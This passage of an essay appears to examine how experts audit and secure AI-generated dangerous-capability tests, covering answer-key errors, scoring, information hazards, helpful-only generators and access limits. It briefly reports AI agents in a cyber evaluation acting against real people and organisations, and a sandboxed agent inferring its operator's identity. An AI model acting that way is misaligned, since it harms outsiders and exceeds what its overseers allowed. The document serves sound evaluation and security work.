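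A model's answers can determine which items an expert has to read. Ansari and colleagues sent reviewers only the 250 of 502 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which halved the work. The organisers of TheoPhysEval similarly went back to contributors about disputed answers. Both methods miss items with a wrong answer key if the model gives the same wrong answer, and items that the model passes by using a shortcut. A sensible reviewer would also check some items that the model passed and read how it reached its answers.

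In biology, triage may identify a disputed answer that experts still can't settle, because a virologist can't redo a dangerous experiment the way the physicists in Chandra and colleagues' study redid their calculations.

**Sampled audits.** An expert who can't check all 1,000 items can check a random 50, which takes 150 hours instead of 3,000. If five are flawed, the best estimate of the error rate for the whole set is 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 22%. That is enough to reject a bad batch or to warn readers that a perfect model would score about 90%. The audit doesn't identify the other flawed items, and its estimate no longer applies once evaluators use a failure filter. The filtered items in the example above had an error rate of 53%, so evaluators need to audit a separate sample of them.

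### Trial data, as in educational testing

To find bad questions without having an expert solve each one again, exam boards try the questions on students and look at who gets them right. A good question has high discrimination, meaning that students who do well on the rest of the test answer it correctly more often than students who do badly.

Evaluators could look for faulty items by comparing the answers of models whose strength they know. If four of five strong models and one of five weak ones get an item right, the difference is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points, and the item is probably sound. If none of the strong models and two of the weak ones match the answer key, the difference is −40 points, and either the key is wrong or the item penalises something that better models do. An expert should check such an item, but evaluators can find it without using any expert time.

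Difficulty alone doesn't provide this information. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that a hard question need not separate strong students from weak ones, and that language models are poor at judging which questions do. Evaluators therefore can't replace the trial with a model's prediction of its result. Earlier attempts to have models act as students also produced error patterns unlike those of real students.

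Trial data can't show whether an item that every available model fails is excellent or impossible, because the difference between strong and weak models is zero either way. Those are the items meant for the successor. Ten models are also a small sample, and models from one developer are not independent test-takers. The method also depends on knowing which models are strong. If evaluators rank the models by their scores on the same test and half its answer keys are wrong, the ranking will be wrong too, and good items will look bad.

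Classroom studies that compare model-written and human-written questions are fairly encouraging. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) gave students multiple-choice questions of both kinds in Portuguese and found no statistically significant difference in difficulty or discrimination. The human-written questions did slightly better on both measures, and students chose the wrong options in them more often, which suggests that people had written more tempting ones. Most questions of both kinds were easy.

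*Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites evidence that students sometimes score lower on model-written questions even when experts had reviewed them favourably. The questions may have been harder than the experts thought, or they may have had flaws the experts missed.

These results come from tests whose writers were more capable than the people taking them. GPT-4o can write a decent reading question for a schoolchild because it can interpret the passage better than the child can. A model writing tests for its successor is less capable than the test-taker, so running trials is the most useful practice evaluators can borrow from education. The finding that model-written questions were nearly as good applies less well to this case.

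### Finer scoring as an alternative to harder items

Dong and colleagues argued in November 2026 that a saturated test often needs a better scoring method rather than new items and the expense that comes with them. Most tests of AI agents record only whether a run passed, not how well it did. In one task, the model has to speed up a slow database query. The grading program measures the running time but records only whether it is below a limit.

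Dong and colleagues draw their main evidence from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which there is always room for a better solution. If a model passes by beating the median human contestant, the top ten models are statistically tied, but scoring the same runs by how well each model did separates them into three groups. Raising the pass mark is a poor substitute for graded scoring. When they set it at the contest winner's level, the newest models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem, so the test could no longer measure the field's progress.

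They propose the score

$$s = G\cdot\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right).$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't, $J$ is the quantity achieved, $J_{\text{base}}$ is a starting level and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is what a human expert achieved. Suppose an expert made a program twice as fast. A model that also doubles the program's speed scores 1, one that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3. Scores are capped at 3 so that a single task can't dominate the average.

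A scoring rule like this suits a generator fairly well, because the generator has to supply a validity check and something to measure but doesn't need to have the best possible answer. Dong and colleagues would let models draft the code for both, with a human audit, but not act as graders.

The method has limits. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, only 18 (20%) measure a quantity. Dong and colleagues found none in their samples from three other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Where pass-or-fail grades still separated the best models, as on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, the finer score separated them less well. The method also doesn't help when an expert grades a laboratory plan with a rubric.

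Evaluators can measure some attacks this way. AISI's two successful models tied on Zero Energy but differed in time and cost, and Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost alongside the score without combining them. But finer scoring restores only the ability to rank models. An argument that a model is safe because it can't carry out an attack fails once the model carries it out, however precisely evaluators score the attack. A finer score could support such an argument only if the threat model set its threshold higher than success alone, for instance at an attack cheap enough to repeat against thousands of companies.

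Evaluators can also study how a model solved the items it got right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated saturation with older models and tests in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A judge model compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how two models solved the same easy items, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict performance on harder items that the judge never saw. Across 16 models, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the saturated scores alone. That baseline was weak because saturated scores are uninformative by construction, and it assigned every new model the average ability of models from the previous half-year.

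In cybersecurity, hiding the models' reasoning nearly quadrupled the prediction error, so the method may work much less well for outside evaluators when a developer keeps that reasoning private. The method also failed in early 2025, when judges calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models. This would have falsely reassured evaluators just as a new kind of training was raising capabilities.

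## Security practice: hazardous content in generated tasks

FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone could read the questions. Evaluators can't publish dangerous-capability tests so freely, because a realistic item may help someone cause the harm evaluators fear. This is an information hazard, a risk from creating or spreading true information. Having a model write the items adds to the hazard because it produces far more text and leaves copies in more places.

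The evidence here consists of policies, developers' reports and arguments. No published study appears to have measured how often hazardous test material leaks, or examined whether a leak has ever helped an attacker.

### How a test item could help an attacker

Suppose a museum quizzes its guards about a side door whose alarm fails in heavy rain. A thief who saw only the question would learn which door to try, and one who also saw the answer key might learn how long the alarm stays off. Fifty such questions, sorted by wing, would come close to a burglary plan, even if former employees had already posted each fact somewhere online.

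Good test-writing practice makes generated tests more hazardous. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes AISI's standards for open-ended questions. Each question should be relevant to a route to harm and hard to answer with a simple web search. The grading guidance should explain in detail what makes an answer correct or partly correct, and the automated grader is instructed to use only that guidance. A question that meets these standards identifies information that is useful for causing harm and hard to find, and its answer key contains that information. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen redacted the two graded examples in their post.

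Even a list of topics can be sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that a report on how AI might help with biological weapons could give someone the idea. It calls such risks "attention hazards."

### What changes when a model writes the items

An expert who writes a test item knows what it contains and can stop when the question gets too close to a usable method. A language model can generate thousands of drafts before anyone reads one. If two experts each spent five minutes deciding whether a draft was too hazardous to keep, reviewing 10,000 drafts would take about 1,670 hours of expert time. Until they finished, nobody would know exactly what the organisation was storing. If 20% of the drafts were usable as test items, the other 8,000 would be rejected, but they could still be hazardous.

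Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, learned in 2021 how easily an exercise can produce hazardous output. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to give a conference talk on how drug-discovery software might be misused. The conference's invitations often prompt speakers to think about misuse of their own work, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. The company's researchers changed their molecule-design program to reward predicted toxicity, which it normally penalised. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity.

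In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described an exercise in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery program to design toxic molecules. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody made or tested the molecules, so the exercise showed how easily people could redirect the program, not that its new molecules were really toxic. It also used a specialised program and involved no test items. But the researchers had only been preparing a talk, and had not thought about the possibility of misuse before then. A team that asks a language model for hard, original items about weapons should also expect some surprises.

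In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez approved the account before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut more details after the researchers had censored it themselves. The journal then released it by accident before telling the researchers. Omitting the details may not have offered much protection, because the program resembled open-source software that anyone could obtain.

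Using language models to write and grade test items also leaves many copies of each item. The generator's working notes may contain hazardous material that never appears in the finished question, and a verifier model receives the draft along with its answer key. AISI typically collected five answers to each question, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that grading an answer five times was often enough to improve reliability. An evaluator who did both would send each question and its key to the grader 25 times per target model. With 1,000 items and ten target models, the grader's logs would hold 250,000 copies unless somebody turned logging off.

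Some of this text could reach the web and then a later model's training data. The later model might learn the hazardous information, and its test score would no longer measure skill. Answers to harmless tests have already leaked. Anthropic corrected its *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* to report 11 more unintended solutions in one set of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved eight.

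### Generators that don't refuse

Ordinary models refuse many of the requests needed to generate hazardous test items. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 system card* describes two forms of one model. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic limits access to it. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would be blocked in biology and cybersecurity, the two subjects that matter most.

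Refusals would also distort the test. Suppose an evaluator requests 100 items on background knowledge and 100 on the hardest steps of an attack, and the generator refuses 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The finished test would have 90 background items and 10 on the hardest steps. The generator might also comply but write a vague answer key, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

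Evaluators therefore need a helpful-only model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They already test such models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks developers for a helpful-only version and a way to turn off other safeguards, because refusals could hide what a model can do. Anthropic tested several helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6 during its training and later used one of Mythos 5.1 in an evaluation of influence campaigns. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied both the expected launch version and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version.

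Using a helpful-only model as the generator carries a different risk, because it chooses the questions itself instead of only answering those chosen by evaluators, as it does when it is the target, and it won't withhold dangerous material. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), covers cyber tests in which evaluators have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. It advises evaluators not to rely solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards, and recommends limited permissions, rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and passwords and other credentials that expire quickly. By the same reasoning, a prompt telling the generator to leave out anything too dangerous would not be an adequate control.

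Developers would probably do much of this work before releasing a model, when some of the safeguards for public use may not yet be in place. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now arise earlier, during development.

### Harmless stand-ins

The surest way to limit the hazard is to test something less dangerous that requires similar knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000, cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it.

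The team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two additional experts judged every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns arose. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the set against US export controls.

The researchers withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set and used them privately to test whether the public questions were a fair substitute. They tested two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, and each model scored about the same on both sets. Each model's two scores remained similar after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. That procedure cut the smaller model's score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

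Two small models scored similarly on the public and private questions, which is fairly good evidence that both sets measured the same kind of knowledge. But with only 122 private questions, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Both sets also came from the same writing project, which may have made them more alike than public and secret knowledge usually are. Similar scores on multiple-choice questions also don't establish that stand-ins would work for a much stronger model doing practical tasks.

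The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test therefore measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The report also describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. An evaluator could run both tests to see whether skill on the first carries over to the second, but would presumably have to guard the second more closely.

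Language models are well suited to writing stand-ins, since an ordinary model may agree to write them and more people can check them. But someone has to confirm that a stand-in predicts the dangerous ability. Li, Pan and colleagues could do this only because they had kept the sensitive questions. AISI also uses substitutes where a direct test would be dangerous, and says that domain experts need to validate them carefully. Stand-ins can greatly reduce, but probably not eliminate, the hazardous text an organisation holds.

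### Dividing items, isolating the generator and deleting drafts

**Dividing an item among reviewers.** Evaluators could give each reviewer only part of an item so that nobody sees a complete method, but then nobody can check whether the parts fit together. Suppose an answer key has ten steps and five reviewers each receive two consecutive ones. Between them, they see only five of the nine connections between consecutive steps. If step 2 produces too little material for step 3, the reviewers of those steps could both approve their parts even though the key is wrong. Separating questions from keys causes a similar problem. AISI finds ambiguities by revising the two together, usually over two or three rounds in which people or models try to answer the questions.

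AISI restricts its staff less drastically. It groups them by role, gives each group different access, lists each group's members by name, and uses code names for the companies and for each test before a release. Only a few people see the items, but they can still review them whole.

Other tests have involved more parties, including an Anthropic trial with at least four organisations. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of 8 to 10 people in this trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and a control group had only basic internet resources. Two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor, provided the participants, and Deloitte, an outside accounting firm, used a detailed rubric to grade the plans.

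Evaluators can run the generator on machines with no internet connection. Isolating the model being tested has a clearer drawback, because without internet access it might fail at attacks it could carry out in the real world. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because real attackers would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was able to resume most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations.

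Isolation hinders a generator less, because evaluators can copy in the documents and software it needs. But isolation doesn't remove information already inside the test environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that a sandboxed agent had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Outside evaluators usually can't run a leading company's model on their own machines, so if they used one to write tests, the drafts would pass through the computers of the company whose next model they want to test. AISI wants companies to guarantee that they won't log its evaluations, mainly to keep the tests from being compromised. Not logging would also keep a company from accumulating a large collection of hazardous text, but the company then couldn't investigate what the generator did if something went wrong.

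Deleting failed drafts removes text that has no further use as a test item, but it also removes evidence. Without the drafts, an auditor can't check whether reviewers rejected good items, or whether the generator consistently wrote poor ones on a particular topic. That pattern could be a sign of missing knowledge or deliberate sabotage. A reasonable compromise would be to keep each draft's general topic and the reason for rejecting it, and delete the text after auditing a small sample. The auditor would then have to trust that the recorded topics and reasons were accurate.

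### Limiting who may see the test

The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts information about biological evaluations by how widely evaluators should share it:

| Audience | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and a redacted sample question |
| Trusted networks | Complete threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
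| Organisations that need it for a decision | Private test sets, specific weaknesses in a model, details of its training data |

The results can change the category. For example, if a test finds a weakness that attackers could exploit, the Forum recommends keeping it private until the developer has fixed it or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed.

A generated set of hazardous biology items would normally belong in the last row, although the Forum sees some value in sharing such sets through trusted networks. The brief has no category for rejected drafts or a generator's logs. Both should probably get at least as much protection as the finished test, because the most hazardous items may be among the rejects, as they were in WMDP.

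Evaluators have other reasons for secrecy. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says that the institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and that it aims to publish only some of its findings.

The main drawback of keeping test questions private is that outsiders can't look for mistakes. They learn very little from the one redacted sample question per test that the Forum recommends, partly because developers choose which question to show. If 29% of the answers in a private set were wrong or misleading, the rate FutureHouse found in Humanity's Last Exam, even a randomly chosen question would have a sound answer 71% of the time.

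In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of that scrutiny with a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It sets out what a developer should disclose about a test and about how the results informed its decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure, when a wider group of reviewers would be especially useful. Better reporting can help outside readers spot a poor method or an overconfident conclusion, but they still can't find errors in an answer key that only the company has read.

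According to the Forum's brief, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. That seems right, because a bad test would then give false reassurance. To keep the test items private, an independent expert with the necessary clearance could check a random sample of 50 and publish only the error rate, though the public would have to trust that expert.

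### Whether the test adds to the danger

Some developers already have models that could write much of this material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as having High capability in biology and chemistry under the company's safety framework. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone. A stored set of hazardous text seems to add little if the developer can generate such text whenever it likes.

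This is a good argument about the developer's own abilities, but an attacker's position is different because the public version of a model has safeguards that a leaked file lacks. A thousand items of 1,000 words each would take up about six megabytes, small enough to email. A company can add safeguards to a model it hosts or shut the model down, but it can't recall a file that people have copied.

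Expert checking also makes the text more useful to a novice. At the 35% success rate from the earlier ten-step example, about seven of a model's 20 answers would be good, and a novice might not be able to tell which. In a finished test, experts have already thrown out or corrected the rest.

Failure filtering makes the finished answer keys even more sensitive. When experts have supplied the right answer to an item that current models get wrong, the key contains information an attacker couldn't get by asking those models, even without safeguards.

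Unchecked drafts are a smaller worry, and in some fields the worry may fade quickly. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so keeping a generator's raw cyber drafts secret may keep similar material from attackers for only a few months. AISI's comparison didn't cover biology.

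The claim that a test adds little risk is therefore most convincing for raw drafts from a generator no better than the models attackers can already use freely. It is fairly convincing for tasks rebuilt from published software flaws, once most users have installed the patch. It is weakest for biology items that current models fail and experts have corrected, which are also the items evaluators most need.
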